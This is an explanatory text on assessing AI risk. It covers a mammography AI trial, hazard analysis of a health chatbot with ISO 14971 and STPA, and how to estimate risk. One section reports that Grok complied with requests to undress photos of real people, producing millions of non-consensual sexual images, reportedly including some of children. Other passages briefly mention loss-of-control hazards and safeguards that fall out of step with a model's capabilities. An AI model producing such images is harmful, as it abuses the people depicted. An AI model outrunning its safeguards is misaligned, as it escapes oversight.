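The provider's test measures only one of the four numbers in the calculation, the miss rate. The hospital group has to get the other three from its own prescriptions, an audit of its pharmacists' work and its patients' records. A provider that promises "fewer injuries" based only on its test has guessed those three numbers.

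Some researchers include harm in their definition of failure, which makes this calculation impossible. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) uses 16 interviews, a survey of 86 practitioners and 874 recorded incidents to study developers who build software on other companies' models. It defines an AI failure as unintended, incorrect or unsafe behaviour "that results in immediate technical harms". Read strictly, that definition gives about 10 failures in the first row of the table, where a software engineer would count 500. The narrower count may suit a study of incidents, since these usually involve harm already. In a hospital, it would discard 490 warnings that something was wrong with the tool. The tool's measured failure rate would also fall whenever pharmacists caught more of its errors, even if the tool itself had not improved.

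### A trial that followed the patients

Researchers can also measure the outcome directly. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that did so in Sweden's breast cancer screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women were randomly assigned to one of two ways of reading mammograms (breast X-rays). In the control group, two radiologists read every image. In the other group, an AI program assigned each image to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers. The trial therefore tested a new division of work between software and staff, whereas the hospital manager in the drug example changed that division without testing it.

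| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The middle three rows measure performance. Sensitivity and specificity are both necessary because breast cancer is rare among the women screened. A program that cleared every woman would be right more than 99% of the time but would never find a cancer. The AI group had the higher sensitivity, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 3% of the time. The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which an expert panel cites in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* along with a 44% cut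 in radiologists' reading work. Among the first 80,033 women, the rates were 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000, a difference that the review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes was not yet statistically significant.

The last row gives the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a reduction of 12%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 41% of the time. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer cases per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

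Gommers and colleagues designed a non-inferiority trial to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a set margin, here 20%. The upper end of the interval was 18%, so the trial succeeded. A headline that AI "prevents 12% of missed cancers" would go beyond the evidence, and the result would not be sufficient proof for a health authority that would tolerate an increase of no more than 10%.

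Performance also improved much more than outcomes did. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. On these figures, most of the extra cancers would not have been found before the next screening. That screening would have found some of them, and finding them sooner may spare women harsher treatment. Others might never have caused problems, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The expert panel thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

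An interval cancer is one step before the final harm, a worse illness or an earlier death, but it is far closer to what patients care about than an error rate on stored images. The result applies to the program used together with radiologists, so a clinic that let the program read mammograms alone could not rely on this result.

### Systems that work and systems that don't

In the drug and screening examples, people are harmed because something was missed. Researchers disagree about how typical this is and which cause assessors neglect.

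Khlaaf's point that a system can do harm while meeting its specification is part of a wider criticism of AI developers, many of whom treat safety as "value alignment", which means making a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf classes alignment as one more requirement, because it describes what somebody wants the system to do. In Khlaaf's view, confusing such requirements with safety has let developers "abdicate safety" by presenting a system that fulfils its purpose as safe.

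Raji and co-authors make nearly the opposite complaint in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). They argue that scholars, journalists and policymakers pay too little attention to whether AI systems work. Proposals for "ethical" AI often skip that question and whether the system brings any benefit. They used case studies to build a taxonomy of how AI systems fail, and they regard attention to functionality as a necessary first step in protecting the people algorithms affect.

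The hiring tool illustrates both arguments. Suppose it picked applicants no better than a lottery would. It might still pass a fairness audit, because a lottery treats all ages alike, so an assessor who began with fairness could approve a useless product. Now suppose the chain asked for a tool that predicts who will take the least leave, and the tool did this very accurately. It would mark down people with chronic illnesses, and greater accuracy would make their position worse. An assessor would find the first problem by asking Raji and co-authors' question, and the second by asking Khlaaf's.

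The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Khlaaf's idea of safety also covers harm from systems that fail at their intended task, and Raji and co-authors call functionality a first step, which leaves room for others. There is a practical reason to ask first whether a system works. If it does not, it has no benefit to weigh against its harms, and the assessment can stop there. If it does, the assessor still has to ask whom it could harm by working.

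Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety as research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, and they want people to judge each effort on its merits. They would therefore compare repairing a broken tool with restraining a working one by how much harm each prevents, without giving either priority in advance. Unlike Khlaaf, they think it is a mistake to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They also think that work on bias, misinformation and privacy belongs at the centre of the field, and that researchers have too often pushed it to the margins.

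### Sexualised images made with Grok

An AI system can do considerable harm while following its users' instructions, as Grok did in the winter of 2025–26. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, built into the social network X. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that on 29 December 2025 X users gained a feature for editing photographs of real people. Typical requests were "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes", according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Grok complied, and the results spread on X.

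The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, looked at a longer period and also counted images of men and children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group used AI to help analyse a sample of 20,000 images and classed 12,995 as sexualised. At that rate, about three million of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in 11 days would be sexualised.

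The Center estimates that about 23,000 images appear to show children. Vergnolle (2026) writes of "at least" 23,000 in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, but the figure is a central estimate. It is based on about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the Center also cautioned that it had not looked at the original photographs or the requests and had not determined who had consented. Some of the three million images may therefore show willing adults or people who do not exist, but the scale of the abuse is beyond doubt.

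Whether Grok failed depends on what it was required to do. A tester who scored how well the feature followed instructions would have counted a convincing undressed image as a success, and a more capable model would have scored higher and done more damage. A refusal test would have exposed the problem, but only if someone had already decided that Grok should refuse. Vergnolle argues that the safeguards "were removed, or never built", and that this was no accident. On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but not what it could do. On 14 January X added technical restrictions on undressing people. An undressed image made on 20 January was a model failure by the standard of those restrictions. On 5 January the feature would have been doing what a user asked by making the same image, but the harm to the woman in the photograph would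 have been the same.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle examined X's three annual reports and found that X had not mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk in any of them. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok belonged in the reports because it was either part of X's service or a related system. The European Commission was investigating and had not announced an outcome when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026.

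Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States also opened investigations, and several countries banned Grok. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, began a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026. Its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), listed the case as open in October, with no finding. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

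During the investigation, Ofcom found a malfunction that, in certain circumstances, let accounts see pornography X had placed behind an age check without passing the check. X corrected this immediately, and in October Ofcom set that part of the case aside without making a finding. The malfunction had no direct connection with the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation. After nine months, it was still the only clear malfunction, and the legal consequences of the images remained undecided.

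British law has a gap here as well. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, provides search or produces pornographic material. EU law now addresses the output itself. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains that since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited the sale and use of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. A provider cannot defend itself against this ban by showing that its system worked as designed. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule and would rather the Commission vigorously enforced the existing ones.

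### What developers expect to go wrong

Model cards offer a way to check whether developers foresee this kind of harm. A model card is a document in which developers describe a model, its purpose and where it may go wrong. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected 461,181 of them in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 64,116 cards, or 14%, had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had not filled in the website's template. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, named any actual risk, and many of these contained text copied from another card.

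Rao and colleagues then used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort the risks into categories. They compared the result with the MIT Risk Repository, which lists 967 risks from researchers' publications, and the AI Incident Database, which held 869 incidents, mostly from news reports.

| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, toxic content, and technical failures or limitations | 81% | 40% | 51% |
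| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

(The 40% is what remains after the researchers' other categories.)

Developers mostly list problems they can see in a test, such as biased outputs or a model that cannot handle texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). These concerns are reasonable, since the categories they fall into account for half of the recorded incidents. Malicious use makes up more than a fifth of incidents but only 4% of what developers list. Most malicious use is fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, where the model may be working correctly for someone who intends harm.

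The comparison with incidents exaggerates the gap somewhat. Each model card entry describes a type of event, so one line about fraud could cover hundreds of scams that the database would list separately. But the researchers' lists also describe types of event, and malicious use appears in them four times as often as on the model cards. Rao and colleagues attribute the researchers' greater interest in social and economic harm to foresight, because such harm develops slowly and rarely makes the news. The sorting was also imperfect. GPT-4o agreed with a human on 84% of a sample of 50 risks, and when the team tested it on the MIT list, it made the most errors on malicious use, misinformation and technical failure.

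The incident figures also bear on Khlaaf's disagreement with Raji and co-authors. Technical failures and limitations account for 24% of incidents and malicious use for 22%, so neither dominates the record. Another 27% involve discrimination or toxic content, which can come from a model that works badly or from one that has accurately learned an unjust pattern.

Even when developers think of misuse, they often describe it too vaguely to help anyone prevent it. One model card for a video model lists "outputs realistic faces" as a risk. That is a capability, and it could lead to a romance scam, a forged political speech or no harm at all. Rao and colleagues recommend that every entry state at least the situation and context in which harm might occur. For a photo editor, a useful entry would be "a user uploads a colleague's picture without her knowledge and asks for a nude version".

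## Identifying hazards in the whole system

Hazard identification is the search for specific hazards and the ways each could reach someone. Safety engineers do it before estimating any risk, because they cannot estimate the probability of a harm they have not thought of.

The search for hazards has to cover more than the model. According to *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, the American Association of Physicists in Medicine found that errors in radiation therapy came more often from workflow and process than from equipment and software. Similarly, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that each AI in a system might operate exactly as trained and still lead to hazards. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, criticise existing methods for examining either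 a single component, such as a dataset, or a single kind of interaction, such as how far a decision-maker relies on an AI assistant, without connecting the two.

Suppose a regional health service puts a chatbot on its website. People describe their symptoms, and the chatbot advises them to stay at home, see a doctor within 24 hours or call an ambulance. The website also has a booking system for doctors' appointments. An engineer can look for hazards by working forwards from what the chatbot is for, or backwards from the losses that everyone wants to avoid.

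### Forwards from the intended purpose

The forward procedure comes from ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices. prEN 18228, a draft standard from CEN-CENELEC, follows much the same order for AI systems in general. The provider starts with the intended purpose, next considers reasonably foreseeable misuse and the characteristics of the system that bear on risk, and then identifies hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations.

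Under the draft, the provider's instructions, advertising and sales material all help define the intended purpose. If the instructions limit the chatbot to questions about adults but an advertisement shows a father asking it about a feverish baby, the provider can hardly claim that babies fall outside the intended purpose.

Without that advertisement, a question about a baby would be reasonably foreseeable misuse. This term covers any use outside the intended purpose that can result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Such misuse can be unintentional, and the term doesn't imply blame. For example, a teenager might claim to be 18, or someone's personal AI agent might pass on a question and shorten the answer.

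The chatbot's most important characteristic here is that it gives advice even when nobody has told it the patient's age. The provider can now write out a full chain.

| Step | Entry for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Advise adults with new symptoms on how soon they need care |
| Foreseeable misuse | A parent asks about a baby |
| Hazard | Advice that is safe for an adult but dangerous for a baby |
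| Risk scenario | The parent of a six-week-old types "fever of 38.5 since this morning" without giving an age. The chatbot recommends rest and fluids, and the parent follows the advice |
| Hazardous situation | A baby with a serious bacterial infection stays at home without treatment |
| Harm | Brain damage or death from sepsis |

The risk scenario needs its own row because the same hazard can reach a baby by another route. A parent might write "age 6", meaning weeks, and the chatbot might treat the number as years. A question about age would prevent the first scenario but not the second.

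Assessors also have to decide how finely to divide the hazards. The Johner Institute describes risk files in which the same hazard appears under names ranging from "lack of biocompatibility" to "botulinum toxin". It advises against using many categories unless the hazards cause different types of harm or require different measures. By that rule, "wrong advice" is too broad a category for the chatbot, because asking for the patient's age protects babies but not an adult with chest pain. The institute also lists hazards that manufacturers tend to overlook, including poor usability, uncoordinated design changes and a device's failure to achieve its purpose.

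### Backwards from the losses

Older methods of hazard analysis go through a system part by part. For example, a radiotherapy team using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, which dates from the 1940s, maps each step of its work, predicts how that step could fail, and scores each failure for likelihood, severity and ease of detection. This suits accidents that begin when one part or step fails. In the early 2000s the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed a different model of accidents, in which safety depends on how people, software and equipment control one another.

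System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method based on that model, and *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes STPA's main target as "unsafe interactions between correctly functioning components".

An analyst using STPA begins by identifying losses, which Rismani and colleagues define as any disregard for, or violation of, something a stakeholder values. A loss of privacy can therefore count as well as an injury. Eclipse, an open-source software foundation, reproduces the STPA handbook's tip that a loss should not refer to a component or a specific cause. The analyst would therefore list "a patient dies or suffers an avoidable injury" rather than "the chatbot gives bad advice", which refers to a component.

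The analyst then identifies system hazards. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines a hazard as a "system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss in a particular worst-case environment. For the health service, one hazard is that a person who needs urgent treatment isn't getting it. Unlike the entry about babies, this describes the state of the whole system without mentioning a faulty part.

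The analyst also draws a boundary around what the organisation can control. Rismani and colleagues give the example of builders who can put up fences on the roof they are repairing but not on the neighbour's. The health service controls the chatbot and the booking system but not how far a patient lives from a hospital, so the analyst assumes the worst case for that distance.

The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. The health service decides how readily the chatbot recommends an ambulance. The chatbot advises patients, and the booking system allocates doctors' time. The chatbot receives feedback through what patients type, while the health service receives monthly figures on conversations and ambulance calls.

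In the third step, the analyst checks each control action for the four kinds of unsafe control action that Thomas (2020) lists in *STPA Introduction*.

| How a control action becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The chatbot does not tell a patient with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance |
| Giving it creates a hazard | The health service makes the chatbot recommend fewer ambulances because the emergency department is full |
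| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The booking system offers an appointment in four days to a patient who should see a doctor within 24 hours |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | The chatbot ends the conversation before the patient can report that the pain has spread |

Safeguards belong in this analysis too. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives the example of an output check that suppresses a model's correct answers.

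The last step is to find causal scenarios, also known as loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur. In the late appointment example, a man describes a hot, swollen calf, and the chatbot correctly tells him to see a doctor within 24 hours because he may have a blood clot. He follows a link to the booking system, which offers him the first free appointment, four days away. The chatbot did not pass on the urgency, and the booking system has no field for it. The man assumes that the health service has read his answers and thinks four days is safe, so he waits, and on the third day the clot reaches his lungs.

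The analyst would turn this into a safety constraint: the booking system must not offer an appointment later than the chatbot advised, and must give the patient a number to call if none is free by then.

### The baby and the swollen leg

The man with the swollen leg got the right advice, so testing the chatbot's advice would have revealed no failure. The booking system also worked as specified. An engineer using the forward procedure could have found the problem but would have had less reason to look for it, because that procedure starts from the chatbot's purpose, and clicking on a link isn't misuse. In STPA, the booking system has its own box in the diagram, and the analyst has to consider what happens if it acts too late.

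An analyst using STPA is more likely to miss the baby. The diagram has a box labelled "patient", and none of the four steps specifically requires the analyst to consider whether the person typing is the patient. A careful analyst might still identify the baby by listing the wrong assumptions the chatbot could make about its users. An analyst following the forward procedure identifies the baby at the second step and ends with a particular injury whose probability an assessor can try to estimate. STPA's worst-case assumption helps an analyst find hazards, but it does not indicate how often the worst case occurs.

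STPA's attention to feedback also reveals a problem with the monthly figures. They don't show whether the patients whom the chatbot told to stay at home recovered or died there. The health service could keep making the chatbot less cautious and see only a fall in hospital demand. To find out what happened to these patients, it would have to follow up some of them.

The forward procedure may be enough for a simple device with one trained user, but for the health service it makes sense to use both methods and to enter the unsafe control actions from STPA as risk scenarios in the same file.

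### STPA on a diagnostic aid

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to software that analyses medical data and suggests a diagnosis for a clinician to check. It lists four losses, including harm to the patient and clinicians' loss of trust in the system. The five hazards it identifies include relying too heavily on the software, rejecting its advice out of distrust, and unclear or inconsistent explanations.

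From five control actions, they derived 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios. In one scenario, the software's explanation is technically correct but does not match the clinician's understanding of how the system works, so the clinician misinterprets it. An accuracy test would not reveal this problem, because the software's diagnosis could still be right.

Hagiwara and colleagues argue that ISO 14971 focuses on risks that lead directly to patient harm and doesn't fully capture risks from the interaction between clinicians and AI. Their own analysis also has a large gap, because it excludes data quality and failures of the algorithm. A hospital would need a separate analysis to discover, for example, that the training images included few patients with dark skin.

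They also tested a possible safeguard, warning the clinician when different methods of explaining the model's output disagree. On 40 images of moles and melanomas, they compared two methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the diagnosis. The highlighted areas overlapped by an average of only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The paper treats 0.4 or less as low agreement, and its example of low agreement scored 0.363, nearly three times the average. A warning based on these two methods would therefore appear for the great majority of images, and clinicians might soon ignore it.

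Two other methods, which compare the concepts behind a diagnosis, agreed better, averaging 0.70 on a different measure. Hagiwara and colleagues have not yet tested the design with clinicians. Their work is good evidence that STPA can find hazards that accuracy tests miss, but it doesn't show that acting on the list makes diagnosis safer.

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three other systems: a tool in the Netherlands that predicts sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin system in Canada, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that an AI system's place in the diagram can change. The sepsis tool advises doctors, but it in effect becomes a controller if a hospital makes its use compulsory. The same would happen to the chatbot if the health service made people finish a conversation with it before speaking to a nurse.

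The three cases also included loss scenarios in which a model's capabilities change after retraining or an update and the safeguards no longer match them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists a mismatch between safeguards and a model's actual capabilities as a hazard in itself. The proposed constraint requires the system to detect the mismatch and either upgrade the safeguards or restrict what the model can do.

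This kind of analysis takes time and depends on judgement. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers monthly for eight months. For the image generators, the analysis required eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. The lead author carried out all three analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, but another analyst might have drawn the boundaries differently.

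### Competing meanings of "hazard"

Guide 51's "potential source of harm" is broad, and people who work on AI have narrowed or replaced it in several ways. They disagree, for example, about whether a hazard requires a malfunction. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. ISO's *Road vehicles functional safety concept phase* explains that the standard does not address how well a system performs when working normally. Under this definition, a software fault that cut off the last line of the chatbot's answer, "call an ambulance", would be a hazard, but the chatbot's failure to ask for a patient's age would not be if nobody had specified that it should ask. A note in the standard, reproduced in the Korean glossary *ISO 26262 용어*, restricts this definition to the ISO 26262 series and gives Guide 51's wording as the more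 general one.

For cars, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, fills much of this gap. It covers hazards that arise because the specification is insufficient or the system cannot perform well enough. The missing question about age would be an insufficient specification, and a failure to recognise an unusual description of a heart attack would be insufficient performance. The 2019 edition also included reasonably foreseeable misuse, but excluded faults covered by ISO 26262 and direct effects of the technology, such as eye damage from a laser sensor. An assessor who used only ISO 21448 for an AI system would therefore miss ordinary breakdowns. The introduction to the current edition (ISO, 2022) makes clear that a safe vehicle needs protection against hazards from both faults and insufficiencies.

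Researchers also disagree about how far back in the causal chain to place the hazard. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) defines AI hazards as the underlying causes of a system's inability to maintain its intended functionality. In the paper's example, a car's software detects light-skinned pedestrians more reliably than dark-skinned ones. The hazard might be biased training data or a poorly chosen measure for training or evaluating the model.

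This definition is useful to developers because they can deal with such causes before the system is in use. Schnitzer and colleagues classify each hazard by the stage of development at which it arises, by whether it is technical, socio-technical or procedural, and by whether it concerns the AI software or the wider application. The classification helps a company decide who should fix each hazard and when.

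The drawback is that an entry such as "biased training data" doesn't identify who could be injured, or how. The definition also leaves out systems that cause harm while working as intended, such as Grok's photo editor before X restricted it.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats a model's capabilities as the hazard. In one of Chin's pathways, the hazard is a model with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) capabilities, the event is the release of a CBRN agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin considers these capabilities hazardous because they are dual-use. The biological knowledge that helps medical research can also help someone make a weapon. A chatbot's ability to identify deadly combinations of medicines is also dual-use, on a smaller scale.

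A list of capabilities would leave out the danger to the baby, which comes from something the chatbot cannot do. Chin does recognise that both incompetence and competence can create risks, and that the line between hazards and other sources of risk is partly subjective. A capability is also hard to remove without losing its benefits, so an assessor still needs to describe how someone could use it to cause harm.

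Safety cases for the most advanced models commonly focus on capabilities. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises such work for inconsistent hazard analysis, because some of it considers only catastrophic harm. Training a model towards the wrong goal is a recognised hazard, and the paper questions whether it should count as one only once the damage reaches billions of dollars. Under Guide 51's definition, it is a hazard whatever the size of the damage. Capability thresholds are for estimating and accepting risk.

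"Risk source" is the broadest of the alternatives. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. According to the paper, other standards use "hazard" and "hazardous situation" for essentially the same concept. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) instead treats hazards and threats as two types of risk source.

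Gipiškis and colleagues designed their catalogue as a checklist, so it is useful that "risk source" is a broad term, which can include human actions and inadequate safeguards. But the term does not distinguish a hazard from a hazardous situation. A list of risk sources could include the chatbot's unsafe advice, the missing field in the booking system and the baby at home without treatment, and a reader could not tell from the list which of them needed attention that night.

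Guide 51's general definition of "hazard" is the best choice for a risk file because it covers malfunctions, insufficiencies and dangerous capabilities. Root causes can go in the column for the sequence of events. Definitions in outside sources are worth checking because they may differ. The OECD, for example, uses "AI hazard" for an event that could have led to harm.

### Exposure and vulnerability

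Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) applies this model to AI. For a volcano, the hazard is the eruption, exposure is the number of people and buildings it could affect, and vulnerability is how defenceless they are, for example because there are no shelters or evacuation plans. If any of the three is absent, there is no risk. Zanotti and colleagues propose using the model alongside the usual combination of probability and severity because it helps people see where they can intervene.

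AI systems differ in whether hazard, exposure or vulnerability causes the most concern. A tool that detects skin cancer involves a serious hazard, because a wrong diagnosis can be fatal. A system that recommends products or videos usually does little harm to any one person, but enormous numbers of people are exposed to it. Social robots that keep older people company or teach children with autism reach few people and seldom injure anyone, but their users are especially vulnerable.

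For the chatbot, each component suggests its own safeguard.

| Component | In the health service | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The chatbot can give advice that is dangerous for a baby | It asks for the patient's date of birth and refers all questions about babies to a nurse |
| Exposure | Everyone in the region can use it | The service first offers it to the patients of one clinic |
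| Vulnerability | Some patients live alone and have nobody to notice if they get worse | A nurse phones these patients the next morning |

An assessor who looked just at the chatbot's advice would probably think of only the first of the three safeguards. The phone call gives a patient who received bad advice a second chance, though it doesn't improve the advice.

Zanotti and colleagues call large language models "multi-hazard systems". The same model can misdiagnose a patient, make a wrong prediction about the stock market or help someone write malicious software, and nobody can list all its uses in advance. A provider cannot remove a hazard that it has not identified, but it can keep the model out of critical settings and limit the number of users at first.

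Zanotti and colleagues think the second approach is difficult because some risks appear only when many people use a system. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 5,000. A trial of 1,000 conversations has only an 18% chance of including a case. A trial of 15,000 has a 95% chance, but about three people would receive dangerous advice. The health service therefore has to keep monitoring after the trial, and somebody has to check what happened to the patients, because a bad answer can look normal in a transcript.

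The components can overlap. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds a fourth component, response, which includes preventive measures. An assessor could count the nurse's phone call as a response or as a reduction in vulnerability, provided that they don't count it as both.

Probability poses a similar danger. Zanotti and colleagues note that disaster researchers often include the likelihood of an event in their hazard analysis, so a "low hazard" may be a rare one. In Guide 51's sense, a hazard has no probability of its own. An assessor who takes a hazard score from a disaster model and then multiplies it by the probability of harm may count the rarity twice and make the risk look smaller than it is.

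## Estimating risk, and why a hazard is not a risk

To decide which hazard on its list to deal with first, the health service needs to know how likely each harm is and how bad it would be.

### From a hazard to an estimate

One hazard on the list was that the chatbot, when asked about a baby, gives advice that is safe only for an adult. To estimate the risk, the assessor first has to define an event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows why with a weather forecast. A "40% chance of rain" can mean that it rained on 40% of similar days, or that it will rain for about 40% of today, which makes rain at some point today almost certain. For an AI system, the event could be "this conversation causes harm" or "some conversation causes harm this year", and the second is far more probable.

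Suppose the health service defines the event as a baby dying or suffering brain damage because a parent followed the chatbot's advice. It expects a million conversations a year and works through the chain of events that leads to this harm, using figures invented for this example.

| Step | Share | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | | 1,000,000 |
| The patient is a young baby with a fever | 1 in 500 | 2,000 |
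| The chatbot gives advice meant for adults | 1 in 10 | 200 |
| The parent follows it | 1 in 2 | 100 |
| The baby has a serious bacterial infection | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Treatment comes too late to prevent brain damage or death | 1 in 10 | 1 |

The estimate is one case a year, or one per million conversations. The first two rows describe exposure, which the service can get from its records. The third row comes from a test of the chatbot, and the last two come from hospital data. The share of parents who follow the advice is probably the least reliable figure, because measuring it would require phoning parents to ask.

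Counting injuries directly would be simpler but doesn't work for rare harms. Suppose no baby is harmed in a trial of 1,000 conversations. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a strict frequentist, who equates probability with observed frequency, would estimate the probability of harm at zero, while a Bayesian would start from a prior estimate and arrive at a probability above zero. Even without a prior, the service would need about three million harmless conversations to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in a million.

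Measuring severity requires a unit or a scale. Money is the usual unit because it lets very different losses be added together, but many people object to putting a price on a death. The alternative is a set of ranked grades. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used five grades from negligible to catastrophic, where catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. Definitions of the top grade vary widely. California's law on advanced AI sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) by Anterola, Ball and colleagues.

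Grades rank harms by severity but don't measure how much worse one is than another. A million deaths might be graded 5 and a negligible harm 1, but the deaths are far more than five times as bad. Multiplying grades, as the supermarket did in its register, can sort entries roughly, but a score of 20 does not mean twice the risk of a score of 10.

### The effect of scale

If each use has probability *p* of causing harm, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one harm in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The next table applies this to the chatbot, with *p* set to one in a million.

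| Where the chatbot runs | Conversations a year | Chance of at least one harm in the year | Average number of harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinic | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| The region | 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| The whole country | 10,000,000 | Over 99.99% | 10 |

The software and the hazard are the same in every row. A provider could advertise a one-in-a-million risk while the health ministry warned that the chatbot was practically certain to injure a baby this year, and both statements would be true.

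Neither figure is much use to the parent of a feverish baby. Only 2,000 of the million conversations are about such a baby, and one of those ends in the harm, so this parent's risk is one in 2,000. The million also includes conversations about sprained ankles, in which nobody was exposed to this hazard.

Small harms can also accumulate in one person. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each slightly affect a user's mental health. The risk per post looks trivial, but someone who reads thousands may be badly affected.

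The formula fails when one cause affects many conversations at once. There might be no injuries for years, and then a faulty update might injure a hundred people in a weekend. The average number of injuries per year could be the same as if they happened independently, but a year without injuries would be much more likely, and the worst year would have many more.

### Ways of combining probability and severity

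The most common way to combine the two is expected risk. For each possible event *E*, the assessor multiplies its probability *P(E)* by its severity *s(E)*, then adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ *P(E)* × *s(E)*

Suppose the health service counts a death, or brain damage in a baby, as a loss of €3 million. It compares three events.

| Event | Average number a year | Severity of each | Expected risk a year |
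|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot sends someone to a needless appointment | 50,000 | €50 | €2.5 million |
| A baby suffers brain damage or dies | 1 | €3 million | €3 million |
| A faulty update tells people with heart attacks to stay at home, and 100 die | 0.001 | €300 million | €300,000 |

On this measure, the needless appointments are more than eight times as great a risk as an update that kills 100 people. Gasiola and colleagues call this the "blind spot" of expected risk, because an extremely severe harm can count as minimal if it is improbable enough. The figures are correct as averages over thousands of years, but no health service runs that long. The ranking also depends on the least reliable number in the table, the one-in-1,000 chance of a disastrous update. If the true chance were one in 50, the update's expected risk would be €6 million and it would rank first.

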